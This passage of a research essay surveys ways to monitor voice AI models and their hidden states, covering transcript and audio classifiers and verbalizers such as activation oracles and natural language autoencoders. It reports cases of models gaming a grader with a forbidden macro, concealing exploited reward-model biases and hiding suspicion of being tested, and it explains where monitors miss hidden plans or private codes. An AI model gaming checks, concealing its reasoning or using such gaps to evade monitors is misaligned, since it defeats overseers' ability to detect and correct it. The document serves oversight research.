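Monitoring the model's own text stream can save some time because no recogniser has to process the sound. In a model like Moshi, which writes each word as it starts to say it, the tenth word would appear in the text at 3.6 seconds, and the system could cut the audio at 4.1 seconds. The listener would still have heard the advice. The monitor would also depend on the text matching the voice, so the text would have to be checked afterwards against an independent transcript.

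A monitor that checks speech word by word works from a less reliable transcript, because a recogniser that must answer immediately has less context and revises its guesses as more sound arrives. The monitor may also raise an alarm at "I want to kill the" just before the word "lights". GPT-Live-Transcribe and Mistral's real-time recogniser therefore both have an adjustable delay. Uberti and Malkani describe the same trade-off for dividing speech into messages. Committing too early produces fragments in an unstable order, while waiting too long delays transcripts "and the features that depend on them". Their server keeps a provisional version of the conversation, which it continues to revise and uses for the chat display, and a final version for the analytics logs. They don't specify which version the safety systems read.

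A live check on a full-duplex model is therefore more like an interruption than a filter. How much this weakens the check depends on the harm. If the danger lies in a single instruction, stopping a second late may be no better than not stopping. But if a model is making a lonely user dependent on it or talking someone into a scam, the harm builds up over minutes or weeks, so a one-second delay hardly matters. Actions are easier to control than words, because a system can hold a payment or command until the check finishes while the conversation continues.

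### What OpenAI discloses about its own checks

In 2024, OpenAI reported that it monitored GPT-4o's voice mode by running its existing text moderation classifier on transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's. It blocked the output when the classifier flagged content in certain high-severity categories. It also blocked the response if the transcript of the user's request contained erotic or violent language.

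The same part of the system card reports tests of how well GPT-4o itself avoids unsafe answers in speech. OpenAI converted its written safety tests to speech, played them to the model and had a classifier score transcripts of the answers. The model avoided unsafe answers in 93% of the spoken tests and 95% of the written ones, which shows that it had learned to refuse about as well in speech as in writing. The tests didn't measure how many of the remaining unsafe answers the moderation classifier would have caught. OpenAI also warned that synthetic voices may not represent real users, since they lack the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of actual calls.

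OpenAI's GPT-Live checks inputs and outputs "as the conversation unfolds". If it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. Separate automated monitors for biology and chemistry can also end a call, and users who repeatedly abuse the system may get degraded service. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether the live checks use transcripts, audio or both. According to Uberti and Malkani, the safety system needs the conversation as separate messages, so at least part of it probably uses transcripts.

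The system card contains many safety scores, but again they are scores for the model. In one set of tests, OpenAI used recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and chose cases that the previous voice model, Advanced Voice Mode, had handled badly. In another, it wrote difficult requests and converted them to speech. The model's scores for three of the categories, with 1.00 as the best possible, were:

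| Category | Real recordings, old model | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, old model | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Emotional reliance stands out because GPT-Live-1's score rose a lot on the synthetic requests but fell slightly on the real ones, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI's general explanation for such differences is that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and that users persist. These are also the conversations where tone probably matters most and a transcript leaves out the most.

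The GPT-Live system card gives no recall, false-alarm rate or delay for the checks. Testers tried to break the model before release with the system-level protections switched off, so their results don't show how much the checks add. *One model talks another one thinks*, a July 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists latency measurements among the details OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI has since published a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1 on its *Deployment safety* page, so the description above applies to the models released in July.

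Even a small error rate would affect many people. OpenAI says more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, though this includes people who only dictate. If each had one conversation a week and the checks wrongly interrupted one in a thousand, 150,000 conversations would be interrupted weekly. OpenAI could measure the checks by repeating its pre-release attacks with the protections switched on, then publishing how many unsafe answers the system stopped and how many seconds of each the listener had already heard. It could measure the false-alarm rate by running the checks on a matching set of harmless calls.

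## Classifiers that work on the audio itself

An audio classifier takes in the recording, so it receives the speaker's tone, the sound of the voice and noises that aren't words, none of which reach a transcript monitor. It outputs either a category of harm, such as "sexual" or "violence", or a decision on whether the voice matches a known one. The input can be the waveform, a spectrogram (a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment) or an embedding (a list of numbers in which another network has summarised the sound).

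### From a recording to a verdict

ToxiAlert, a classifier for harmful speech that Ba, Yi and colleagues present in *Beyond Content* (2026), is a typical small one. It passes the first 25 seconds of each recording to wav2vec 2.0, a network that had already learned general features of speech. That network turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, which two small networks take as input. The first estimates the probability that the words are harmful and, separately, the probability that the delivery is. The second divides its probability among seven kinds of harm and "safe". Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 75.0% without the first network, so learning whether the harm is in the words, the delivery or both apparently helps the classifier to recognise it.

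Voice matching checks whether two recordings have the same speaker, so it needs no categories of harm. An encoder turns each recording into a vector that depends mostly on who is speaking, and the program measures how closely the vector's direction matches that of a reference recording's vector. If the similarity is above a threshold, the program treats the two voices as the same. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the program wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same speaker. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

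### Small classifiers and audio-language judges

The alternative to a small dedicated classifier is a judge, a general language model that can take in audio. The judge receives the recording with written instructions and answers in words, such as "unsafe, fraud". An operator can change the policy by rewriting the instructions, whereas a dedicated classifier would need new labelled recordings. But a judge is usually slower. *AudioGuard*, discussed below, measured 0.8 to 3.2 seconds per recording for five judges. According to *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), small models take only about 0.3 seconds even when they transcribe the speech first and then check the text.

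Judges are also poor at telling voices apart. Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, gave six audio-language models pairs of recordings from celebrity interviews and asked how likely it was that both came from the same person. Equal error rates ranged from 22% to 48%, while a dedicated speaker encoder, ECAPA-TDNN, stayed below 1% on the same recordings. Most of the general models identified a speaker's sex correctly more than 90% of the time, so they detect broad features of a voice but not enough to identify the speaker. The test may understate their ability, because they used at most 16 of the 101 possible confidence scores. When Thebaud and colleagues trained a small language model to use the dedicated encoder's vector as input, its error rate dropped to between 1% and 2%.

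In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) found that hearing the audio did little to help the best audio judge detect harmful content when it already had a correct transcript. They took 100 harmless spoken dialogues and made 24,000 variants, each with one unsafe turn. Judges scored the safety of each dialogue from 0 to 1. Sensitivity was the average drop in score after the unsafe turn, taken at the severity level where the drop was smallest. In the main comparison, the best audio judge reached a sensitivity of 0.280 with both the sound and a correct transcript, about the same with the transcript alone, and 0.154 with the sound alone. LLaMA, a text-only judge, reached 0.457 on correct transcripts. On transcripts from a speech recogniser that got about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong, it reached 0.282, about the same as the best audio judge.

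That comparison favours text, because GPT-4o wrote the unsafe turns and put the harm into the words. Audio did help some judges rank the severity of hateful or deceptive speech. Some also still reacted when Ivry and Watanabe reversed the sound in 160-millisecond pieces, which destroys the words but keeps the timing and loudness. However, the reaction didn't always improve their judgments. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that a judge with access to the audio will reason reliably about tone.

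In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), models that answer users often detected a child's voice or slurred speech but answered as if they hadn't. If models that judge recordings do the same, operators should probably tell them which vocal cues matter instead of asking only whether a recording is safe.

### AudioGuard

Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, combine a dedicated classifier with a transcript monitor. The two parts run in parallel:

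- SoundGuard uses the same type of speaker encoder that did well in the voice-matching test, with a small network on top. It recognises more than 6,000 public figures, children's voices, and sounds such as gunfire, screams, sexual sounds, break-ins, fights and crashes.
- ContentGuard transcribes the speech and passes the text to a small language model. The model labels it safe or assigns one of 15 categories: hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence, weapons, privacy, criminal activity, harassment, drugs, illegal activity, unauthorised advice, misinformation, fraud, terrorism and other risks.

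Each part gives scores between 0 and 1, and written rules combine them. A rule applies if every sound score s<sub>k</sub> and every content score c<sub>l</sub> that it mentions reaches its threshold τ:

s<sub>k</sub> ≥ τ<sub>k</sub> for all sounds k in the rule, and c<sub>l</sub> ≥ τ<sub>l</sub> for all content risks l in the rule

Suppose a recording scores 0.8 for a child's voice and 0.6 for sexual content. With both thresholds at 0.5, the rule for this combination applies and the system blocks the recording. An adult saying the same words would not trigger this rule, though another might apply. Operators can rewrite the rules for a new service without retraining, but they have to choose the thresholds carefully. On the researchers' own benchmark, average accuracy was 86.6% with thresholds of 0.5, 35.8% with 0.1 and 40.4% with 0.9.

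The benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, is based on the published policies of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord. Its 13,535 English recordings include sound effects from public collections and synthetic speech in the voices of children and celebrities. The researchers also translated 1,350 examples into each of 16 other languages. To test for false alarms, they added harmless recordings with suspicious features, such as a siren in a film.

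The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A system had to identify both the voice and the content risk on the benchmark's speech. The attacks in the third column used ElevenLabs' voice generator, and the fourth column averages four benchmarks by other researchers.

| System | Speech | Sounds without speech | ElevenLabs attacks | Outside benchmarks | Seconds per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
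| AudioGuard | 83.2 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9 | 72.0 | 40.0 | 82.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5 | 60.7 | 36.2 | 70.3 | 1.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.5 | 59.7 | 10.3 | 64.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3n | 19.4 | 37.9 | 42.7 | 66.7 | 0.8 |

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with five audio-language judges but not with a system that reads only transcripts, so the results don't show how much AudioGuard would add to an ordinary transcript monitor. Their benchmark would also have been unfair to a transcript-only system, because they kept unsafe recordings only if existing transcript moderation had missed them.

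AudioGuard's large lead on speech comes almost entirely from the voices. On the words alone, Gemini 3 was right 93.4% of the time and AudioGuard 93.6%. The judges lost because they had to answer with the celebrity's name or "Child", and Thebaud and colleagues' results suggest that general models can't do this well. Some judges may also have been trained to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voice, and it refused in 98% of the cases where it should have. If GPT-Audio had similar training, its score partly reflects a privacy rule. On the outside benchmarks, AudioGuard led Gemini 3 by only four points.

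Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that AudioGuard got both the voice and the content right in 89.0% of cases on the ElevenLabs attacks, but that SoundGuard alone was right in only 79.0%. Under the paper's own definition, the combined score can't be higher than the score of either part. The speed comparison is uneven too, because AudioGuard ran on a local graphics processor, while the times for Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio include sending the audio over the internet.

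### Checking the model's own voice

The best-known audio classifier in a commercial product is the one OpenAI built in 2024 to catch GPT-4o imitating the user's voice. The Decoder describes a case in which the model shouted "No!" and continued in a voice like the user's. The classifier compares the model's voice with the approved preset voice as the model speaks, and blocks the output if they don't match.

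Checking for a few approved voices is easier than recognising celebrities. AudioGuard needs a reference for every person it protects, so it can't recognise an imitation of somebody who isn't on its list. OpenAI's classifier only has to recognise the approved voices and can treat any other voice as a fault, including an imitation of a user whose voice is new to it.

OpenAI reported a recall of 1.0, meaning the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation in its internal tests. Precision, the share of alarms that were genuine, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. But precision depends on how common the fault is, and OpenAI didn't publish the mix of its test cases. If half of the English cases contained a wrong voice, the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the rest. At that rate, a service where one conversation in 10,000 has this fault would get more than 400 false alarms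 for each genuine one. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might cut off more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

OpenAI has since released several voice models without publishing comparable figures. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 in May. The trade site SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that classifiers monitor API sessions and can halt some of them. For GPT-Live, OpenAI mentions "new safeguards specifically for the new voice modality".

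### When the sound and the words disagree

The methods differ most when only one of the voice, the tone or the wording is at fault. The table gives the likely result for each method, assuming that the speech recogniser transcribes the words correctly.

| Case | Transcript monitor | Voice matching | Tone classifier | Audio-language judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday", in an imitation of the user's voice | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Unreliable |
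| "See you tomorrow, then", in a menacing tone | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it | Often misses it |
| Instructions for a poison, in a calm, approved voice | Catches it | Misses it | Unreliable | Usually catches it |
| A harmless-sounding answer that serves a hidden plan | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The evidence on tone comes mainly from ToxiAlert. When only the delivery was harmful, it recognised 91.6% of sarcastic, 97.6% of frightening and 98.1% of sexual recordings. Two general models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rarely identified the delivery as the source of harm. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, was 0.3 and Gemini's was 19.6, compared with 83.3 for ToxiAlert.

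None of this tests a threat carried only by tone. Ba and colleagues found that delivery alone was consistently harmful only in sarcasm, horror and sexual content, so the frightening recordings are the closest substitute for such a threat. AudioGuard would probably miss it as well, because SoundGuard has labels for voices and sounds but not for a menacing tone.

ToxiAlert is much weaker when the harm is mostly in the words. It assigned the right category to 66.0% of violent recordings and 39.3% of discriminatory ones. A service therefore needs a transcript monitor, a voice matcher and a tone classifier to catch the first three cases.

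None of them can detect the last case because they assess only what the model says and how it says it. If a model chooses harmless words and speaks them in the approved voice, the audio doesn't reveal the reasoning behind them. An overseer would have to examine the model's internal activity.

### How well the results carry over to real calls

Much of the speech in these tests is synthetic, including all the speech Kang and colleagues made for their benchmark and 39% of the ToxiAlert recordings. Synthetic speech lets researchers vary the voice while keeping the words the same, but it may make detection easier. Ba and colleagues picked synthetic characters that were likely to sound harmful, so ToxiAlert may partly have learned to recognise those characters.

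ToxiAlert did much worse on recordings from another collection. It detected 80.9% of the harmful ones, but its reported balanced accuracy of 72.3% implies that it also flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. An operator could hardly use a monitor with so many false alarms. The other collection defines harm by the words alone, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

Some judges flag silent recordings as harmful. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced harmful recordings with silence and tested 15 systems. Several, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, never flagged the silence, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, always did. MiniCPM-o-4.5 flagged none of it at first and 96% after the researchers trained it to detect harm. The same training raised its recall on spoken attacks from 26% to 73%, so a test with only harmful recordings would have shown only the improvement.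 AudioGuard was not among the 15 systems, and no independent group appears to have repeated its results. In its developers' own test, background noise lowered its accuracy on speech only from 83.2% to 79.3%.

Language coverage is uneven. ToxiAlert's recordings are all in English. The part of AudioGuard that reads transcripts was trained on English examples, and its F1 score was 0.86 out of 1 in English, 0.69 in French and 0.56 in Hindi. The test sentences in other languages were machine translations read by synthetic voices, so performance on native speakers' slang and accents could be worse.

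There is some evidence on bias, but it concerns the people a speaker mentions, not the speaker. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, labelled 1,954 recordings in English and Spanish. They compared a classifier that used both sound and transcript with a version trained the same way but given only the transcript. When a recording mentioned a demographic group, the text-only version raised more false alarms than usual and the version with sound raised fewer. Correcting the transcripts by hand made little difference to this bias, so speech recognition errors weren't the main cause. However, the version with sound had the lowest overall F1 score of the four classifiers in the study, and one ordinary text classifier also had few false alarms.

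Error rates by the speaker's accent, sex or age are harder to find. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o itself behaved safely with 27 different English voices and found no variation, but it split its voice classifier's results only into English and other languages. Kang and colleagues don't report how often SoundGuard mistakes adults for children, an error that could unfairly block an adult with a high voice. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, cites research on how voice matching differs by accent and gender, so methods for measuring such gaps exist.

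### Live video

Live video poses a similar problem, because viewers see the pictures as the model generates them. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system that the video company Runway built for this. It first checks the user's request, then sends frames from the stream to a classifier, which takes less than half a second on average. If the classifier finds prohibited content, the system stops the stream. The system also checks the whole recording before the user can download or share it, since a frame can seem harmless without the frames before and after it.

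In Runway's tests, the check on the request blocked the most problematic content. Borderline requests sometimes got through, and viewers briefly saw prohibited images before the stream stopped. Runway doesn't report how much the frame checks missed or how often they stopped harmless videos.

Video may be harder to monitor than sound. The systems that Wang and colleagues tested caught 90% of harmful content on average when it came as audio alone, but only 42% when it came as video alone. The two systems that caught nearly all the harmful videos also each flagged about half of the blank ones.

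## Translating hidden states into text

If a model follows a hidden plan while using harmless words and an approved voice, its hidden states may contain the only evidence of the plan. A verbalizer turns hidden states into words, which an overseer can pass to an ordinary text monitor. The simplest verbalizer needs no training and produces single words. The most elaborate ones are language models that write a few hundred words about one state.

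### The logit lens

In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist took the step that turns a model's last hidden state into token probabilities, applied it to hidden states from lower layers and called the method the logit lens. For the state h<sub>l</sub> at layer l, it computes:

p<sub>l</sub> = softmax(W × norm(h<sub>l</sub>))

W is the model's own output matrix, with one row of numbers per token, and norm rescales the state as the model itself would. Multiplying a token's row by the state, number by number, and adding up the products gives the token's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a state has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the vocabulary has three tokens. Without the rescaling, the calculation looks like this:

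| Token | Row of W | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (1, 1) | 3 | 88% |
| 40 | (0, 1) | 1 | 12% |
| cat | (−1, 0) | −2 | Under 1% |

The logit lens suits Coconut's continuous thoughts because they come from the last layer, whose states W normally converts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, give an example from Coconut on GPT-2. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long she spent on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. These are the numbers among the three most likely tokens for each successive state before the answer:

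| State | Numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30, −20, 20 |
| 3 | None |
| 4 | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40, 7.0, 44 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 70, 74 |

This is close to the written solution, which is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The logit lens output lacks the operators, as it usually does for these models.

The logit lens can only show single tokens, but many concepts need several. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) therefore ranks whole candidate phrases by comparing their vectors with the hidden state. To check that the ranking depends on the state, it keeps the candidates fixed, swaps in a different state, and tests whether the ranking changes.

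States from lower layers are also harder to read, since W was made for the last layer. Anthropic's Jacobian lens addresses this by estimating how small changes in an intermediate state affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar states and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. It better revealed the intermediate results of a model's reasoning, though they call the work preliminary. Aswal and colleagues mention a case in which the Jacobian lens suggested that a model was using a certain strategy, but interventions on the model did not support this.

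### Decoders trained on written steps

SIM-CoT's decoder learns during training to rebuild a written step from each thought, and it can serve as a verbalizer afterwards. It writes complete steps, so its output can include the operators that the logit lens tends to miss.

However, such a decoder needs examples with written steps, which exist for school arithmetic but not for methods a model has found on its own. The decoder has also learned to write only solution steps, so it would presumably write a plausible step even for a thought that contained something else. SIM-CoT makes the thoughts easier to decode, but Aswal and colleagues caution that this stronger supervision doesn't prove that the thoughts carry out faithful reasoning.

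### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's hidden states. Its developers need training questions with known answers, but nobody can read the hidden states to get those answers. *LatentQA* introduced a way to create such questions. For example, researchers can instruct a model to talk like a pirate, save its hidden states during a conversation, and ask the oracle about the model's tone, which they already know from the instruction.

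Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions. Their method works as follows:

1. The monitored model processes a text, and a program saves some of its hidden states from a middle layer.
2. The overseer writes a question for the oracle, which is a retrained copy of the same model. The question contains one placeholder token for each saved state.
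3. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each saved state v to the oracle's own state h at the placeholder, using h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖. The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the added vector is always as long as h.
4. The oracle's remaining layers process the result, and the oracle writes an answer.

The training data included questions about hidden instructions, yes/no questions ("Is this statement true?"), and exercises in predicting the words before or after a saved state, for a total of about a million examples. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion parameters took only ten hours on one graphics processor.

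Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracles could find information that was absent from the text. One set of models, based on Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, produced hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, while the best earlier tool that used the model's internals, a method based on the logit lens, named it in 4%. In another test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed encoded instructions and concealed them. The oracle identified the instructions in 59% of cases, and the best earlier tool of this kind did so in 52%.

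Oracles did less well on facts that the models had learned in training about invented people. Given only the states from "My name is" and a person's name, the oracles correctly answered about 14% of questions for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open-weight models got more than 80% right when asked directly. The facts may not have been in those states, but an overseer who relied on the oracle would have missed most of what the models knew about these people.

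The oracles also answer when they have little information, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

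*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the further problem that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from a hidden state and base its answer on that text alone. Such an answer may score well in a test, but it is useless to a monitor that already has the text.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state without needing a question or a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, use two copies of the monitored model. The first receives a hidden state h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ of the state from the description alone. Training minimises the average squared distance between h and ĥ.

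The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all states. A reconstructor that returned this average for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The describing model cannot at first put a hidden state into words, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start by training both copies on summaries of the texts the states came from. This brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the describing model for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and penalises it for straying too far from its earlier way of writing. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose, because the main score does not reward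 clarity or truth.

Even so, the descriptions revealed what the models had left out of their written reasoning. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. The model didn't explain why in its text, but the autoencoder's descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned the suspicion in writing. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to reduce these signs. In a blackmail test, however, the autoencoder's descriptions contained fewer signs than the model's own writing, probably because the researchers generated descriptions for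 only 50 tokens of each long response.

The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder generated a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

### What researchers have recovered from latent reasoners

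Early studies of CODI, including *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* by Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), suggested that it uses its thoughts as a scratchpad, storing numbers and intermediate results for later steps. According to Aswal and colleagues, these studies relied on the logit lens, measurements of attention, and copying hidden states from one run into another. Most of the evidence came from a single kind of task.

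Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to measure how often whole solutions can be read from the hidden states. They tested Coconut and CODI on GSM8k word problems with six thoughts, using both a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama for each method. A program worked backwards from the answer, searching the ten most likely tokens at each state for a known correct solution. The stricter version of the search also required the numbers used in each step to appear in earlier states, while the looser version allowed them to come from the question.

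| What the program searched for | Found, strict version | Found, looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, Coconut on GPT-2, problem solved | 65% | 93% |
| Correct solution, other three models, problem solved | 8–17% | 65–71% |
| Correct solution, all four models, problem not solved | – | 24–36% |
| Solutions to unrelated problems, as a control | – | 2–8% |

The control shows that the program can't find an arbitrary solution in the ten tokens. But Coconut on GPT-2 solved a third of the problems, so the 93% covers only about 31 of every 100 problems. The search also requires a known solution, which an overseer usually wouldn't have.

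Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, which takes the most likely whole number at each thought and searches for a calculation that would produce it. The method then changes one of the numbers in the question and checks whether the result changes as expected. In Carmen's problem, for example, changing 3 crosswords to 6 should change the 30 to 60. The method made three such checks per step on 460 suitable problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a complete solution that passed at least one check at every step for 93% of correct answers, and one that passed all three for 67%. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower for Coconut on the larger Llama.

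A missing solution could therefore warn an overseer that an answer is probably wrong, but it also leaves the method with the least information about the cases that most need explaining. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that the thoughts may be readable only because both models learned from written solutions. If a model learned latent reasoning from the start, the logit lens might not work on it.

They also checked how much the latent thoughts contribute, using an approach from Cywiński and colleagues. They trained models on the same data to answer either immediately, after latent thoughts, or after written reasoning. On arithmetic, the models with latent thoughts scored between 2.4 points worse and 5.9 points better than those that answered immediately. Much of the advantage that latent reasoners show in other comparisons may therefore come from their training data.

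Aswal and colleagues (June 2026) found that the same readable numbers can appear in a model without continuous thoughts. They used the logit lens on GPT-2 models trained for arithmetic and counted how often the decoded tokens matched intermediate results from the written solution. A model with meaningless pause tokens in place of thoughts had more matches overall than CODI. Its numbers may well reflect real calculations in its ordinary layers, but they can't be evidence that it reasons by feeding hidden states back to itself.

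Another of their models, a version of Coconut with a different mix of training stages, makes the danger for an overseer clearer. Its thoughts showed a pattern similar to CODI's, and an overseer could have read them as the model's working. Yet removing the thoughts raised the model's accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%.

All these models are small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied the causal role of thoughts in somewhat larger versions of Coconut and CODI, but the largest had only four billion parameters.

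### Why a fluent translation may be wrong

The main objection to relying on a trained verbalizer can be put as an argument:

1. A language model can write fluent text about any hidden state, including one it can't interpret.
2. Fluency is therefore not evidence that a translation is accurate.
3. People normally check a translation by comparing it with the original, but nobody can read a hidden state.
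4. An overseer therefore can't distinguish an accurate translation from an invented one just by reading it.

An overseer can compare claims about the model's input with the input itself, but this doesn't work for claims about what the model intends. Anthropic says it scores descriptions by reconstruction because there is no direct way to check them.

If the reconstructor can rebuild a state from a description, the description must contain information about that state, but a reader may take different information from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the FVE compares vectors and doesn't check the description's claims. The two copies could also develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so any such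 code contributed little to the reconstruction.

A description can also score well by quoting the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant that received the states from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions shared an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens with the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the variant reached about 0.8. The researchers saw no major harm in their other tests, but much of a good score can evidently come from text the monitor already has.

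The FVE is also an average over everything in the states. If a secret accounted for 1% of the variance, a description could leave it out and still score 0.8. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the differences were too noisy to judge individual claims reliably.

Researchers can plant a fact in a model to have a known answer to check against, as in the tests with secret words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of the systems that score AI answers during training, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor with access to the autoencoder could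 discover the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data.

The text from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the scoring systems behind them, so an overseer who had chosen that layer would have missed the cause. The describing model also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have reproduced the invented study from its own training instead of finding it in the hidden state. That makes little difference to an audit, because the secret is real either way, but it matters to a monitor that has to judge what caused a particular answer.

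A more direct test is to change a hidden state and observe the effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the autoencoder's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into states, and added the difference to the model's own state. The model changed its rhyme as intended in about half of the attempts.

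That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model had been told in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and changed the state to match, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit contained no number that the model could have copied. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public API.

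Interventions are the best of these checks because they connect a description to behaviour. But each one tests a single claim, and the researcher has to know in advance which behaviour should change. A description such as "waiting for a better opportunity" would be hard to test this way, and live monitoring would rarely leave time for it.

### A concept without a word

Suppose a sales model has learned to combine a caller's speaking rate, the pauses before each answer and the time of day into one quantity that predicts when the caller will give in. English has no word for this quantity. Each kind of verbalizer would probably handle it differently:

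| Verbalizer | Likely output |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Single words for related things, such as "tired" or "yes" |
| Step decoder | A step in the format of its training examples |
| Activation oracle | An answer to whatever the overseer asked, which may be about something else |
| Natural language autoencoder | A paraphrase, such as "caller likely to give in soon" |

A monitor could raise an alarm based on the paraphrase, so a missing word is not a serious problem by itself. A concept with neither a word nor a short description, such as an arbitrary mixture of thousands of features, is harder to handle. An autoencoder could leave it out, which would lower the FVE. But existing autoencoders already fail to explain 20 to 40% of the variance, so an overseer couldn't tell an unnamed concept from ordinary imprecision. Alternatively, training could give an ordinary phrase a private meaning, which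 would keep the FVE high and mislead the reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related possibility that some information in hidden states is "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to describe the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. They don't know how common this is and say it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far. That is weak reassurance, since an auditor who relies on descriptions is unlikely to notice information that descriptions can't express. A better test would be to train a model to act on an arbitrary mixture of features and see whether people who read the descriptions can predict what it does.

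### Speech models and monitoring in practice

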